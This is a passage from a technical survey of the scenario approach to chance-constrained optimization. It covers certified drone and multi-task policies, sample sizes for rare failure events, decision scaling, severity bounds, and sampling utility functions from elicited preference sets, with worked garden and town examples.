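The user may also be unable to observe a scenario's constraint exactly. Suppose each scenario is a type of weather, and the user wants to know how likely a drone is to reach its target in that weather. The user can only estimate this probability from a limited number of flights.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, certify a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in this situation. They train the policy on one set of environments and evaluate it on N others. For each of the N environments, they calculate a lower bound on the policy's performance that is wrong with probability at most γ. The guaranteed performance level is the lowest of these bounds.

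With N = 300 and γ = 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 3.0%. This already exceeds a total risk of β = 1%, so the user cannot simply require all the bounds to be right. Instead, the theorem requires only K of them to be right and finds ε from

β = probability that fewer than K bounds are right + Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, N − K.

To see why, let t be the level that performance in a new environment falls below with probability ε. The certificate is wrong only if the guaranteed level is above t, which means all N lower bounds are above t. If at least K of these bounds hold, then at least K true performances are above t, and at most N − K are below it. The sum is the probability of drawing so few environments with performance below t.

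For K = 299, the first term is 0.04%, which leaves 0.96% for the second and gives ε = 2.2%. With exactly known performances, ε would be 1.5%. The experiments report a slightly higher certified level of 2.7%. For a simulated drone, with up to a million flights in each environment, the results were:

| Environments discarded | Certified ε | Estimated violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
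| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Without discarding, the guaranteed success probability was 0.7100, while the lowest true success probability among the environments was 0.7110.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) extends this to policies that handle many tasks. The user now fixes a required performance in advance and counts how many of the n lower bounds are below it. The best K depends on this count, so the theorem divides β by n + 1 to cover every possible K.

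This division weakens the guarantee. With 200 tasks, β = 1%, γ = 10⁻⁴ and no bound below the requirement, ε is 7.2%. Lowering γ to 10⁻⁵ reduces ε to 6.1% but makes the lower bounds slightly more conservative. If performance lies between 0 and 1 and the user runs the policy 1,000 times per task, the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.076 below the observed average instead of 0.068. Each task counts as a single scenario, however many times the user runs the policy on it.

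The theorem accounts for errors only among the tasks whose bounds meet the requirement. Overestimates are more likely to be in this group, so accounting for errors among all n tasks is safer. This makes little difference when few tasks fall short. In the experiments, which included a grid world and simulated robots, the certified share of tasks never exceeded the share estimated from ten million runs per environment. Both methods assume that future environments or tasks have the same distribution as the sampled ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to reality for future work.

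### How the sample size grows for rare events

A sample from the right distribution can still be too small to contain the events that matter. For d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵, the 2008 theorem requires 29,513 scenarios at ε = 0.001, about 295,000 at 10⁻⁴, 3 million at 10⁻⁵ and 30 million at 10⁻⁶. For a fully supported problem, no formula could give a sample size below 9,999,999 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

Such levels occur in practice. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) cites failure probabilities below 10⁻⁴ for critical structures and a target of roughly 10⁻⁴ for power shortages.

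They reduce the sample size by making assumptions about the tail of the distribution, the part that contains extreme values. They certify a less demanding level with a moderate sample, then move the decision farther into the safe region. Suppose the task is to cover values from an exponential distribution, where δ exceeds x with probability e^(−x). Multiplying x by s changes this probability to e^(−sx), the old probability raised to the power s. Doubling a solution certified at 10⁻³ therefore reduces its violation probability to at most 10⁻⁶. For β = 10⁻⁵, this takes 11,508 scenarios instead of 11.5 million.

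In general, the method uses a tail index α, which is 1 for the exponential distribution and 2 for the normal. Multiplying the decision by s raises a small violation probability roughly to the power s^α. The user therefore chooses N as if the violation level were ε^(1/s^α). If safe decisions grow in proportion to the uncertainty, the user replaces x with x/s in every sampled constraint. If they shrink, as the size of a risky investment does, the user replaces x with sx. For a normal distribution, one variable and β = 0.01, the explicit sample-size formula gives:

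| ε | No scaling | s = 1.2 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 11,211 | 1,359 | 64 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 112,104 | 6,721 | 113 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 11.2 million | about 165,000 | 355 |

### What decision scaling assumes

The negative logarithm of the probability density must grow like the distance from the origin raised to the power α. This condition holds for normal, gamma and Weibull distributions, among others, but not for distributions with heavier tails. For example, if δ exceeds x with probability 1/x², doubling a solution certified at 10⁻³ reduces the level only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 250 times the target of 10⁻⁶. The constraint must also scale consistently when the decision and the uncertainty both become large, or when one grows as the other shrinks. Choi and colleagues provide an algorithm that checks this for polynomials and similar functions.

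The user has to know α or estimate it from the data. Suppose the distribution is exponential but the user assumes α = 2, with s = 1.2 and a target of 10⁻⁶. The certified level before scaling is 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, and scaling lowers it only to 10⁻⁵, ten times the target.

Even with the right α, the guarantee is only asymptotic. With probability at least 1 − β, the ratio of ln V to ln ε is at least 1 in the limit as ε tends to zero. For a particular ε, V can exceed ε with probability greater than β. For the 355 normal draws in the table, doubling the largest draw gives V above 10⁻⁶ with probability 4.4%, although β is 1%. With s = 1.2 this probability is about 0.2%, so moderate scaling is safer here and still reduces the sample size by a factor of about 70.

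### How often a constraint fails and how badly

V measures how often a constraint fails but not by how much. Suppose x is a financial reserve and δ a random loss. Three distributions can give the same V of 1% with very different consequences:

| Distribution of the loss | Reserve exceeded with probability 1% | Average excess when the loss exceeds the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.99 | 0.005 |
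| Exponential with mean 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), for x ≥ 1 | 21.5 | 43 |

A scenario certificate cannot tell these cases apart, because it assumes nothing about P. Bounding the severity requires further assumptions.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, give two conditions under which a small V implies that every violation is small:

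- The constraint function f changes by at most L times the distance that δ moves, for every decision.
- Every ball of radius r around a possible value of δ has probability at least g(r), where g increases with r.

Suppose a decision with V ≤ ε violates its worst constraint by an amount h. By the first condition, f remains positive at every possible δ within distance h/L of the worst one. The decision therefore fails throughout a ball of radius h/L, and by the second condition this ball has probability at least g(h/L). Since V is at most ε, g(h/L) cannot exceed ε. Writing g⁻¹ for the inverse of g, this means that

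h ≤ L g⁻¹(ε).

The second condition fails if δ is unbounded, as with normal noise, or if P gives zero probability to a region that the robust program must protect against.

### The gap to the robust optimum

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues need a third condition to turn h into a bound on the objective. There must be a known decision x₀ that satisfies every constraint with a margin m, so that f(x₀, δ) ≤ −m for all δ. An example is a portfolio that holds only safe assets.

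The user can blend the scenario solution with x₀, giving x₀ the weight h/(h + m). By convexity, the blend's worst constraint value is at most

h × m/(h + m) − m × h/(h + m) = 0,

so the blend is a feasible decision for the robust program. Its cost exceeds that of the scenario solution by at most h/m times the difference between the cost of x₀ and the lowest possible cost. With probability at least 1 − β, this also limits the gap between the scenario minimum and the robust minimum. The sample size is the same as in the 2008 theorem.

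In a max-min problem, the user can lower the guaranteed level by h. The worst-case utility over all δ is at least this lowered level, and the robust optimum lies between the lowered level and the original one.

The blend or the lower level is necessary because the scenario solution may be infeasible for the robust program no matter how many samples are drawn. For example, the largest of N uniform draws between 0 and 1 is always below 1.

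The bound can also be loose. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues test it on a problem with two variables and a random angle as δ, where the robust minimum is −1.414. With 60 scenarios, V is at most 0.1 with probability 98.6%, and the theorem limits the gap to 0.89. The known solution of the chance-constrained program shows that the gap is at most 0.07 when V is at most 0.1.

A greater difficulty is the dimension of δ. If δ has m components and is uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, the ball with the lowest probability is at a corner. Measuring distance by the largest change in any component, a ball of radius r there has probability r^m. With L = 1, h is therefore at most ε^(1/m). For a max-min problem with d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵, this gives:

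| Components of δ | Bound on h at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for h ≤ 0.1 | N needed for h ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 285 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2,942 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 29,513 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 10⁻⁶ | about 30 million |

Each additional component multiplies N by about ten, because a serious failure can occupy a corner of the cube whose probability shrinks exponentially with the number of components. A bound on the worst case therefore loses the advantage that a bound on V has over a grid. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest that this is inherent in bounding the robust optimum by sampling.

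### Limiting the expected shortfall

Limiting the expected shortfall, which is the average cost in the worst cases, also takes severity into account. The relaxed programs described earlier can minimize the average of the largest sampled deviations. *A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control* (Arastou, Carè and colleagues, 2025) instead uses such an average as a constraint, for a water network that buys electricity at random prices. The controller minimizes the average pumping cost over N price scenarios, and the average of the k largest costs must not exceed a limit M.

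They certify an upper bound on the probability that the cost under a new price scenario will exceed the sampled expected shortfall. A cost above the shortfall is also above the k-th largest sampled cost, so the new scenario would be among the k most expensive for the chosen decision. The proof bounds the probability that a new scenario would be among the k most expensive for at least one possible decision. It uses Garatti and Campi's upper limit on V, where s is the number of sampled scenarios that are among the k most expensive for at least one decision. Since the sampled shortfall is at most M, the probability that a new cost exceeds M is also at most the certified bound.

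Counting these scenarios is difficult because it requires examining every possible decision. Arastou and colleagues propose a heuristic that samples decisions and counts every scenario that is among the k most expensive for at least one of them. The heuristic can miss scenarios, which would make the certified level too low. Their test for missed scenarios does not fully cover a search that is repeated until it passes the test.

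Minimizing the average of the k largest costs makes the controller avoid very expensive outcomes in the sample. But the certificate bounds only how often a new cost exceeds M, so the true expected shortfall could still be higher than M if the sample contains no extreme prices.

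## Sampling utility functions from an elicited set

In the applications so far, the uncertain parameter mostly described the outside world, such as prices, disturbances or patients, but it can also be the decision maker's utility function. The decision maker may have said enough to rule out many utility functions but not to single one out. A scenario program can then sample from those that remain.

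### Preferences with gaps

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person compares lotteries by their expected utility under a single utility function. The theory assumes completeness, which means the person can rank any two lotteries. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory that drops this assumption.

Suppose a person's utility is 0 for £0 and 1 for £100, and let a be the utility of £50. The person prefers a sure £50 to a 50% chance of £100, and prefers a 70% chance of £100 to a sure £50, but cannot decide for chances in between. These preferences imply only that a is between 0.5 and 0.7.

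One response is to pick a single function that agrees with every preference the person has, such as a = 0.6. Economists call this an Aumann utility. But it also ranks the sure £50 above a 55% chance of £100, a choice on which the person has no view, so it hides where the person is undecided. Aumann utilities do not exist under all the conditions first proposed. Aumann's 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* withdrew one theorem as stated and restored it for preferences defined by finitely many linear functions, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

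Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep all the functions. They show that if preferences satisfy the standard independence and continuity axioms, and the set of prizes is compact, there is a set U of utility functions such that

the person weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q for every u in U.

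When the functions disagree, the person has no preference. In the example, U contains every a from 0.5 to 0.7. Gorno (2017) proved in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that one can always choose the set so that every function in it is an Aumann utility. In the example, this means leaving out the endpoints 0.5 and 0.7, which a continuous random draw would select with probability zero.

### From answers to a polyhedron

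A utility function for money has a value at every amount, so a computer needs a finite description of it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, use functions that are linear between chosen breakpoints. The increments v₁, …, v_n, the rises in utility from one breakpoint to the next, describe such a function completely. They are nonnegative and sum to 1.

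The expected utility of any lottery is a linear function of the increments, so each answer to a pairwise question gives a linear inequality. With breakpoints at £0, £25, £50, £75 and £100, a preference for a sure £50 over an even chance of £0 or £100 means that v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0.5. Risk aversion adds v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ ≥ v₄. The utility set is the polyhedron, a region with flat faces, formed by the increments that satisfy all the inequalities.

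Well-chosen questions shrink the set quickly. In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from market research. They fit an ellipsoid inside the current polyhedron and find the two points where its longest axis meets the polyhedron's boundary. These points represent two very different utility functions, which they use to construct a choice between a risky lottery and a certain outcome. The answer cuts the polyhedron. The piecewise linear functions only approximate the true utility function, which can put the cut in the wrong place, so the method adds the outcomes of new lotteries as breakpoints.

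### Maximizing the worst case over the set

Armbruster and Delage proposed choosing the decision whose worst expected utility over the set is highest:

maximize over x the minimum over u in U of E[u(ξ(x))],

where ξ(x) is the random outcome of decision x. They considered concave and S-shaped utility functions, and showed that under mild conditions the problem reduces to a linear program. The same criterion can serve a group. In *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018) note that it then judges each decision by the member who likes it least.

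Sampling is used here to avoid excessive caution, not to make the problem solvable, since a linear program can often handle the entire set. After only a few answers the set is still large, and a single extreme function in it can determine the decision. Zhang and colleagues reduce caution without sampling. They take a central point of the polyhedron as the best estimate of the utility function and limit how far the worst case may move from it, with separate limits in different directions. Their method requires no probability distribution over the utility functions, but it does not measure how many of them the decision fails for.

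### The sampled-utility program

The scenario version draws N functions u₁, …, u_N independently from a distribution P on the utility set and solves:

maximize t subject to uᵢ(x) ≥ t for i = 1, …, N.

If outcomes are random, uᵢ(x) stands for the expected utility of x under the i-th function. The terms of the theorems then mean the following:

| Term | Meaning for sampled utilities |
|---|---|
| Scenario | One utility function, with the constraint that it must rate x at t or higher |
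| P | The distribution over the utility set |
| Guaranteed level t | The lowest utility of x among the functions kept |
| V | The probability that a newly drawn function rates x below t |
| ε and β | The certified limit on V, and the chance that a sample makes it wrong |
| k | The number of sampled functions that the user ignores |
| Support constraint | A function whose removal changes the decision or the level |

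V is a probability over utility functions, not over outcomes. A decision with V = 0 can still turn out badly, because the expectation inside uᵢ(x) averages good and bad outcomes.

d counts the decision variables, including t, and not the dimension of the utility set. A choice of nine amounts has d = 10 and needs the same number of sampled functions whether each function has two increments or two thousand.

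The convex bounds require each uᵢ to be concave in x. This holds for a portfolio, where wealth is linear in the amounts invested, if the investor is risk-averse. It fails for the S-shaped functions that describe people who take risks to avoid losses. With several attributes, risk aversion does not imply concavity either. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, give the example

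u(x, y) = x + y − (xy)^(1/4).

The function u satisfies a common definition of multivariate risk aversion, which requires preferring a good result on one attribute and a bad result on the other to an even chance of good results on both or bad results on both. But u is not concave, because it is 1 at (1, 1) and 6 at (4, 4), and its value at the midpoint is 3.42, less than the average of 3.5.

Haskell and colleagues work with quasi-concave functions, for which a blend of two options is at least as good as the worse of them. If outcomes are linear in x, the decisions with utility at least t form a convex set for any fixed t. The user can therefore fix t in advance, minimize cost subject to uᵢ(x) ≥ t, and use the convex bounds, as long as the sampled constraints can always be satisfied together. For other functions, the user can turn to the certificates for non-convex decisions and for finite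 lists.

### A worked example: how much to spend

Suppose a decision maker must choose an amount x ≥ 0 to spend on a garden. The utility functions are

u_w(x) = 2w√x − x,

where w is the weight on the garden's benefits and the last term is the cost. Spending nothing has utility 0 for every w. Two answers can define the utility set. A preference for spending 0.16 over nothing means that 0.8w − 0.16 ≥ 0, so w is at least 0.2. A preference for nothing over spending 4 means that 4w − 4 ≤ 0, so w is at most 1.

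Each function is concave in x and can be rewritten as w² − (√x − w)², so it is maximized at x = w², where the utility is w². For any positive x, a lower w means a lower utility, so the lowest weight determines the worst case. The fully robust decision is therefore x = 0.2² = 0.04, which guarantees a utility of 0.04.

Now let w be uniform on [0.2, 1], draw N = 200 weights and discard the k lowest. If the lowest weight kept is w*, the solution is x = w*² with guaranteed level w*². A new function rates x below this level exactly when its weight is below w*, so V = (w* − 0.2)/0.8, which averages (k + 1)/201. With β = 10⁻⁶ the results are:

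| k | Mean V | Guaranteed level at that V | Certified ε, general theorem | Certified ε, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.042 | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 0.080 | 25.9% | 23.3% |
| 60 | 30.3% | 0.196 | 50.0% | 46.7% |

The general figures come from the theorem for discarded constraints with d = 2, since the variables are x and t. The exact figures use the formula for d = 1, because a single weight determines both variables. Even the exact figures are well above the mean of V, because 200 is a small sample for such a small β. With 2,000 functions and 600 discards, V would again average 30%, but the exact certificate would be about 35%.

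Discarding 60 functions raises the guaranteed level almost fivefold from the robust 0.04, but it can leave a discarded function worse off. At x = 0.196, the function with w = 0.2 has a utility of about −0.019, which is worse than doing nothing, as is the utility for every weight below 0.221. These weights make up 2.7% of the distribution, so most of the functions that count as violations still favour the garden over no garden.

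Asking another question can achieve as much as discarding. If the decision maker also prefers spending 0.64 to spending nothing, w must be at least 0.4. The robust guarantee then rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and no function in the remaining set falls below it. An answer that raised the minimum w to 0.6 would raise the guarantee to 0.36, a larger increase than the first. This is consistent with a theorem in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set* (Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra, 2015), which shows that as a utility set widens steadily from a smaller set to a larger one, the worst-case optimum falls by less with each step. Questions narrow the set instead, so the early answers may bring the smallest gains.

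### Drawing functions from a polyhedron

A utility set with many increments is harder to sample than a single weight. Drawing increments at random and keeping only those that satisfy every inequality can discard almost every draw. With ten increments between equally spaced outcomes, only about one draw in 3.6 million (10 factorial) has them in decreasing order, as risk aversion requires.

Hit-and-run sampling avoids this waste by moving around inside the polyhedron:

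1. Start from any point in the interior.
2. Choose a direction at random.
3. Find where the line through the current point in that direction enters and leaves the polyhedron.
4. Move to a uniformly random point on the segment between, and return to the second step.

For example, suppose three increments must be in decreasing order and the starting point is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the random direction shifts utility between the first two increments, the segment runs from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the next point might be (0.47, 0.33, 0.2). Each inequality is linear, so finding the ends of the segment takes one division per inequality. After many steps, the point's distribution is nearly uniform over the polyhedron.

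The theorems require independent points, but successive points in a run are close together and therefore dependent. The user can get independent points by taking one from each of N separate runs, though after a finite run the point's distribution is only approximately uniform. If that distribution is within τ of uniform in total variation distance, a level certified at ε becomes ε + τ, as for any other shift in P.

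Uniform sampling also depends on the breakpoints in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose the only information is that more money is better, and consider the utility of half the maximum amount. The probability that it exceeds 0.6, which indicates clear risk aversion, is:

| Equally spaced increments | Probability that the midpoint's utility exceeds 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 2% |

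The utility at the midpoint is the sum of the first half of the increments. With many increments, their random differences cancel out and the sum is usually close to 0.5. A finer grid therefore makes nearly all the sampled functions close to risk-neutral overall, although it was meant only to approximate curves more accurately. A solution certified at ε = 5% on the finest grid could fail for every clearly risk-averse function.

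### A common scale

The constraint uᵢ(x) ≥ t compares utilities across functions, but preferences alone do not fix a common scale. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002), a manuscript with the same main theorem as Dubra and colleagues' article, shows that two sets of functions represent the same preferences whenever they generate the same closed convex cone once all constant functions are included. Doubling any function in the set, or adding a constant to it, therefore leaves the preferences unchanged.

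Such changes do affect the worst case. In the garden example, dividing each u_w by w² gives every function a maximum of 1. The lowest utility now comes from w = 0.2 when spending is too high and from w = 1 when it is too low. The two utilities are equal at √x = 1/3, so the robust decision rises from 0.04 to 0.11, although every function still ranks all the options as before.

Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra follow common practice and scale every utility function so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. This is a convention when the functions describe one person, but across several people it assumes that moving from the worst outcome to the best matters equally to each. Haskell and colleagues instead measure each function's gain over a benchmark option, so adding a constant to a function has no effect, but multiplying it by one still does.

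### Minimizing regret instead

The regret of a decision under u is the utility it gives up compared with the best decision for that u. Hu and colleagues mention work by Boutilier and colleagues and by Vayanos and colleagues that minimizes the worst regret over a utility set, in the latter case to reduce the caution of worst-case utility. The sampled version is:

minimize r subject to [max over y of uᵢ(y)] − uᵢ(x) ≤ r for i = 1, …, N.

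The user first maximizes each sampled utility function, which takes N separate optimizations. Each maximum is then a fixed number, so the constraints are convex whenever the uᵢ are concave, and the same theorems apply. V is the probability that the decision's regret exceeds r under a newly sampled function.

In the garden example the regret is (w − √x)². The worst-case regret over the full set is smallest at √x = 0.6, halfway between the extreme weights, which gives x = 0.36 and a regret of at most 0.16. This spending is nine times the robust choice of 0.04, which has a regret of 0.64 when w = 1. But when w = 0.2, spending 0.36 gives a utility of −0.12. Minimizing the worst-case regret guards against missed opportunities as well as losses, so it does not guarantee a result at least as good as spending nothing.

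Adding a constant to a utility function does not change regret, but rescaling the function does. If every function has a maximum of 1, regret is 1 minus utility, and both criteria give x = 0.11.

With 200 sampled weights, the smallest and the largest determine the regret solution. The problem is therefore fully supported with d = 2, and the certificate of 8.0% for k = 0 is exact. Discarding either the 60 lowest or the 60 highest weights reduces the worst regret from about 0.16 to about 0.08, but x is about 0.52 without the lowest weights and about 0.23 without the highest. Since w is uniform, chance differences in the sample determine which option looks slightly better, and therefore whose preferences are left out.

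### How the choice of measure changes the certificate

The two answers in the garden example established that w lies between 0.2 and 1, but they gave no reason to make w uniform. Someone could equally well describe each function by w², the maximum gain from the garden under that function, and make w² uniform on [0.04, 1]. The utility set is the same, but low weights are now less probable. The decision x = 0.196 fails for every weight below 0.443, and the probability of such a weight falls from 30% to about 16%.

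If the user instead draws 200 functions from the new distribution and discards 60, V again averages 30% and the certified ε does not change. But the decision rises to about 0.33, and the utility for w = 0.2 falls to −0.10. Under the original distribution, this decision would fail for 47% of the functions.

The choice of distribution matters much less when no samples are discarded, because the lowest of 200 weights is close to 0.2 either way. The guaranteed level is then about 0.045 under the new distribution and 0.042 under the old one.

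A user who finds both distributions reasonable can certify a decision for both instead of choosing between them. Any set of weights is at most three times as probable when w is uniform as when w² is uniform, so a decision certified at level ε with w² uniform is also certified at level 3ε with w uniform. The user still has to decide which distributions are reasonable.

### Shares, credences and arbitrary weights

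The distribution has a factual meaning if the functions belong to different people. Suppose the garden is for a town and the 200 weights come from randomly chosen residents. V is then the share of residents who rate the decision below t. This share is the same whether the survey records w or w², because the sampling is over residents. The usual conditions for a survey still apply. If people who dislike gardens seldom reply, the certificate describes only the people who reply.

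A distribution can also express degrees of belief about one person's utility function. There is then a single true w, and V is the probability that this person rates the decision below t. Drawing more functions from the distribution makes β negligible and brings ε closer to V, but it provides no information about the person, so the certificate still depends on how good those beliefs are.

Someone who has both a credence and a common scale could also maximize average utility. When w is uniform, its mean is 0.6, so the best decision is x = 0.36, with an average utility of 0.36. The decision that discards 60 functions averages 0.34, and the fully robust decision averages 0.20. The average depends on how strongly each function favours or opposes the decision, while V does not.

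Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shopper, Hannah, who is undecided between two jackets. One of her two utility functions assigns jacket A 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.4, while both assign jacket B 0.5. B therefore has the better worst case. If her past choices show that the first function applies at least half the time, A's average utility is at least 0.65, and Hu and colleagues consider A the more reasonable choice. A chance constraint with ε = 0.05 would select A only if the first function had a probability of at least 95%, in which case A would guarantee 0.9.

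In their model, Hannah's preferences change with her mood or situation, so the probability of a utility function is the share of occasions on which it describes her preferences. A decision with V = 10% therefore disappoints her on about one occasion in ten, whereas if her preference were fixed but unknown, the same decision would disappoint her either every time or never. The model also allows her to give contradictory answers, which would leave the ordinary utility set empty.

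Often the distribution is neither a share nor a credence. If a user samples uniformly from a polyhedron because no better distribution is available, V = 30% means that the decision falls below t for 30% of the set's volume, in coordinates that the user picked. That figure can help compare decisions within one analysis, but it isn't evidence that the decision probably satisfies the true function.

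### When discarding is defensible

In the town, discarding overrides a minority, but the argument for it is that full robustness lets the least interested resident decide for everyone. If residents' utilities are comparable, moving from x = 0.04 to x = 0.196 lowers utility by about 0.06 for a resident with w = 0.2 and raises it by about 0.33 for a resident with w = 1.

The case against it is that the decision always ignores the preferences of the residents with the lowest weights, rather than those of a random 30%, because discarding them improves the guaranteed level most. If the town makes ten similar decisions this way, the same people may lose each time. A limit on V does not protect them, since it restricts how many people fall below the level, not which people. A town that would not accept the same 30% of its residents repeatedly losing therefore cannot justify the decision by its certificate.

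If one person has a fixed but unknown preference, the true function may be among those discarded. Under a well-founded credence this is an ordinary risk, and accepting it can be sensible if the possible loss is small. Here a person with w = 0.2 would lose 0.06 compared with the robust decision. With an arbitrary weighting, the 30% does not measure the probability of that loss. Discarding then favours the functions that are easiest to satisfy, without any evidence that the person holds one of them. It is better to ask about the region before discarding it, and a single question might settle the matter, as the choice between spending 0.64 and nothing did.

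The user can also limit the harm to the discarded functions by adding a floor that applies to the entire utility set:

u(x) ≥ u(doing nothing) for every u in U.

In the garden example, the function with w = 0.2 is the strictest and requires x to be at most 0.16. If the user discards the same 60 functions and adds this limit, x falls from 0.196 to 0.16, but the guaranteed level falls only from 0.196 to 0.194, and V stays at 30%. The floor depends on neither P nor the scale of the functions, because it compares two options within each function. In Dubra and colleagues' terms, the floor requires the person's incomplete preferences to already rank the decision at least as high as doing nothing.

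## Experiments with sampled utility and reward functions, 2010 to 2026

Researchers in reinforcement learning, medicine and decision analysis have also optimized decisions against many possible objectives at once. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high total reward, the reward function takes the place of the utility function. None of the methods below uses the scenario theorems, but applying the theorems shows what guarantees some of the experiments could have provided.

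### Percentile optimization

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied agents that repeatedly choose an action, collect a reward and move at random to a new state. The user has a probability distribution for the unknown reward function r and looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

maximize y subject to P{r : the policy's expected return under r is at least y} ≥ 1 − ε.

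This is the chance-constrained version of the sampled-utility program, with y as the guaranteed level. The expected return averages over the random moves, so ε covers only the risk of being wrong about the rewards. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore calls y a (1 − ε)-guarantee with respect to the uncertain parameters.

The problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Normally distributed rewards are an exception. A policy's return adds up the rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, so the return is also normal. If its mean is m and its standard deviation is s, the constraint becomes

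y ≤ m − zs,

where z is 1.645 for ε = 0.05. For ε below one half this is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

Suppose an agent has two actions. The first has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second has an estimated reward of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, always taking the first action guarantees a reward of 0.84 at ε = 0.05, and always taking the second guarantees 0.71. The best policy takes the second action about 22% of the time and guarantees 0.88, because the two errors partly cancel.

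The violation guarantee is exact if the rewards have the assumed distribution, and it has no β because the method draws no sample. For other distributions, the user could sample reward functions and solve a scenario program. The program is linear in the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. With 100 states and five actions there are 500 frequencies, linked by 100 equations, which leaves 400 free variables. The level adds one, so d is 401. The explicit sample-size formula then gives about 16,600 reward functions for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶.

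Later work applies the same criterion when the probabilities of moving between states are also uncertain. In *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the user sets the level of caution with α = 1 − ε, where α = 1 gives the fully robust policy. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates the criterion by a worst case over a set of parameters. This is tractable if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action.

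### How often each option wins

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis is an older method that samples preferences without optimizing against the worst of them. In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) asked which preferences would make each option the best. The user repeatedly draws random weights for the criteria, adds up each option's weighted scores and records the winner. An option's acceptability index is the share of draws in which it wins. Its central weights, the average of the weights for which it wins, describe the preferences of a typical supporter. Lahdelma and Salminen's 2001 extension, *SMAA-2*, also reports how often each option comes second, third and so on.

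The method can use partial information about preferences. Van Valkenhoef's software estimates the indices from random draws, and a companion package samples only weights that satisfy given linear constraints. IMI PROTECT, a European research project on medicines, tried the method on the benefits and risks of the drug rimonabant with four levels of information about the weights: none, ranges, a ranking of the criteria, and specific values.

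Choosing the option with the highest acceptability can give a different result from choosing the one with the highest guaranteed utility. Suppose option A scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.45 on both. If the weight on the first criterion is uniform between 0 and 1, A and B each rank first for half the weights and C never does. But C has a utility of 0.45 for every weight, while A falls below 0.45 for 45% of the weights, so the max-min criterion selects C. The full set of ranks gives more information than the acceptability index because it also shows that C comes second for 90% of the weights and last for only 10%.

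An acceptability index is an estimate with ordinary sampling error, at most about half a percentage point for 10,000 draws. It doesn't bound V, but the same draws could be used to do so because the list of options is finite. If the user chooses among ten options by their lowest utility over 10,000 sampled weights, the formula for finite lists gives ε = 0.16% for β = 10⁻⁶.

Sampling whole utility functions is harder than sampling weights. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, examined a common method that draws random numbers, sorts them and assigns them in order to the performance levels of the available options. They showed that the spacing of these levels biases the sampled functions. In one example, most of the 12 levels lie in the lower half of a scale from 0 to 100, and a performance of 50 receives an average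 utility of 9/11, or 0.82. In another, most lie in the upper half, and the same performance receives an average utility of 2/11, or 0.18, although the decision maker's preferences have not changed.

Adding more levels at equal distances removes this bias but makes the functions nearly linear, as a fine grid does when the user samples utility increments. Dias and Vetschera avoid this by first drawing the utility at the midpoint of the scale, uniformly between 0 and 1. They then draw the utilities at the midpoints of the two halves, each between the values on either side, and continue in this way. The midpoint's utility then exceeds 0.6 with probability 40%, however fine the grid.

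### Treatments for patients with uncertain priorities

In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023), Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues use sampled preferences to choose a sequence of treatments for one patient. The patient's utility is a weighted sum of several outcomes, such as pain and physical function, and questionnaire answers give a probability distribution for the weights. Their main policy maximizes average utility. In simulations modelled on a two-stage trial for chronic back pain, it outperformed methods that combined the outcomes naively or relied on the patient's latest satisfaction rating.

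They also propose a modal policy, which chooses the treatment that is best for the largest share of sampled weights. This amounts to an acceptability analysis for each patient. If a treatment is best for a share α of the weights, its average utility falls short of the highest possible average by at most

√((1 − α)/α) × σ,

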